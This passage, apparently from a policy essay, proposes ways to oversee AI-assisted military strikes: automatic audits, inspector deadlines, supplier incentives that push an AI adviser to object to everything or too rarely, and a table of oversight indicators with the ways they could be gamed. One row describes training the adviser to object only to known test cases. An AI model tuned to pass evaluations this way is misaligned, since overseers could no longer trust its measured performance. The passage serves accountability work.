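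A deadline would make this kind of neglect visible. If an inspector hasn't issued a finding within, say, 60 days, the system could automatically send the case number and date to a second office, such as the GAO. The deadline should run from the day of the strike, because officials can always put off declaring a report complete, as the Minab inquiry may yet show.

### Automatic audits after strikes

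Waldman and Paradis propose that an independent auditor automatically review every strike that bypassed the normal targeting process. The more of the process a unit had followed, the lighter the audit would be. They argue that a special operator who knows an audit will follow will think harder about whether a strike is really self-defence. The audits would also show which partner forces supply reliable information.

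They point to a precedent in Israel, where the Supreme Court ruled that the army could carry out targeted killings only under certain conditions, including a thorough, independent investigation after each one. The Pentagon has less capacity for such reviews than it did when they wrote. Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett argue in *From Promise to Peril* (2026) that Hegseth's reversal of work on civilian harm has contributed to more casualties and left victims without redress.

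At first, there could be too many cases to check fully. If commanders claimed self-defence for 80% of 340 daily strikes, there would be 272 cases a day to audit. If a full check took one person a working day, checking them all would require 272 auditors. Three people could instead spend five minutes on each case, about 23 hours of work in total, and pass on the doubtful ones for a full check. If the audits worked and the share fell to 5%, there would be only 17 cases a day, and auditors could check each one fully.

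Some officers will worry that a soldier under fire will hesitate for fear of a later audit. The audit takes none of the soldier's time in the fight, but the fear of it could still matter. Auditors could reduce that fear by closing cases quickly when the recordings show an obvious attack. They should have been able to close the Deir al-Zour case, for example, in an afternoon.

Other proposals go further. An opinion article in Responsible Statecraft calls for suppliers to disclose their algorithms to the people reviewing strikes, and for independent investigations with binding access, modelled on those in aviation. Hudson proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should trigger an independent review and a temporary suspension of the AI system in similar missions. This would get attention quickly, but it would also give the armed force a reason to judge the evidence not credible,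 and the supplier a strong reason to make sure its system never fails to warn.

### An adviser that objects to everything

A supplier that people blame for missed warnings can protect itself by making the adviser warn about nearly everything. After a disaster it can then point to the objection. Suppose a missed warning costs the supplier *M* in lawsuits and lost contracts, and a mistaken objection costs it *c* in complaints. If *p* is the chance that a target is flawed, the supplier does best when the adviser objects whenever

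*p* > *c* / (*c* + *M*).

If a missed warning costs the supplier 999 times as much as a mistaken one, the adviser should object whenever the chance of a flaw exceeds 0.1%. In the earlier example, 2% of the 1,000 nominations were flawed, so the adviser would object to nearly all of them. If it objected to all 1,000, only 20 objections would be correct, and a commander would learn nothing about any particular target beyond the base rate.

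A careless commander would gain too. When every file contains an overridden warning, the warning about the school looks like all the others.

Hospitals have had some success sorting alerts by severity. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared two medical centres that used the same drug interaction alerts. Doctors accepted 29% of the alerts at the centre where the software ranked them by severity, and 10% at the other. The centres may have differed in other ways, and the software at the first blocked the most dangerous combinations outright. Still, the result is encouraging for military systems in which the AI has to mark its most serious objections.

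An armed force could also limit how many objections may interrupt a commander, for example to 65 per 1,000 nominations, and send the rest to an analyst. The adviser would then have to rank its objections. The limit would need to rise when the nominations were unusually bad, or the adviser would use up its interruptions when commanders most needed them.

The contract matters more than the interface because it sets *M* and *c*. The armed force could test the adviser on old cases with known flaws and pay the supplier based on both the adviser's missed warnings and its false alarms. If the adviser passed those tests, the supplier could receive some protection from blame for a single miss.

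Suppliers also have commercial reasons to make an AI adviser that objects too rarely. The customer may find objections annoying, and after the dispute with Anthropic, a company might worry about selling the Pentagon a model that seems to hesitate. This pressure is probably stronger than the pressure to object to everything in ordinary times, though that may reverse in the months after a disaster.

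### Warning signs an inspector could compute

Inspectors can calculate several figures from the log without opening every file. To measure repeated wording, for instance, software could check whether each five-word sequence in a justification also appears in the unit's other justifications. Because military phrases will always recur, inspectors would look for units with far more repetition than others doing similar work.

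The inspector could compare the share of decisions marked urgent before and after the override rule takes effect. If it jumps from 20% to 60% in a month when the enemy attacked no more often than before, people are probably using the urgent exception to avoid the form.

All these figures are vulnerable to Goodhart's law. Once people are judged by a measure, they start trying to improve the number rather than what it measures. The table shows how that might happen.

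| Indicator | Warning sign | How people could game it | What the inspector could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objection rate by model version, on fixed test cases | A sharp fall after an update | Train the adviser to object to the test cases | Keep the cases secret and replace some each month |
| Strikes with no request for advice | A rising share | Ask for advice but leave out key files | Missing files for each nomination |
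| Objections withdrawn after more questions | Many withdrawals without new evidence | Attach a worthless document as "new evidence" | A sample of the documents |
| Repeated wording | Far more repetition than in similar units | Have a chatbot rephrase the text | Whether the cited evidence exists |
| Time from objection to signature | Too short to read the objection | Leave the screen open for two minutes | Whether the commander can explain the objection |
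| Share of urgent exceptions | A rise without more enemy attacks | Label urgent strikes as planned and use a stock reason | Radio and aircraft times |
| Share of objections that prove correct | A fall towards the base rate | Mark awkward cases as "unresolved" | An outside judgement of a sample |
| Age of the oldest unreviewed file | Months without a finding | Open and close files without reading them | A short written finding for each |

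Most of these signs can also have innocent causes. A surprise offensive, for example, would raise the share of urgent strikes. Inspectors should use these figures, like override counts, only to choose which files to read.

They could also wait until each month ends, then pick two or three indicators at random to examine closely. An officer who wanted to look good would then have to keep all eight in order, which might be more work than writing honest justifications.
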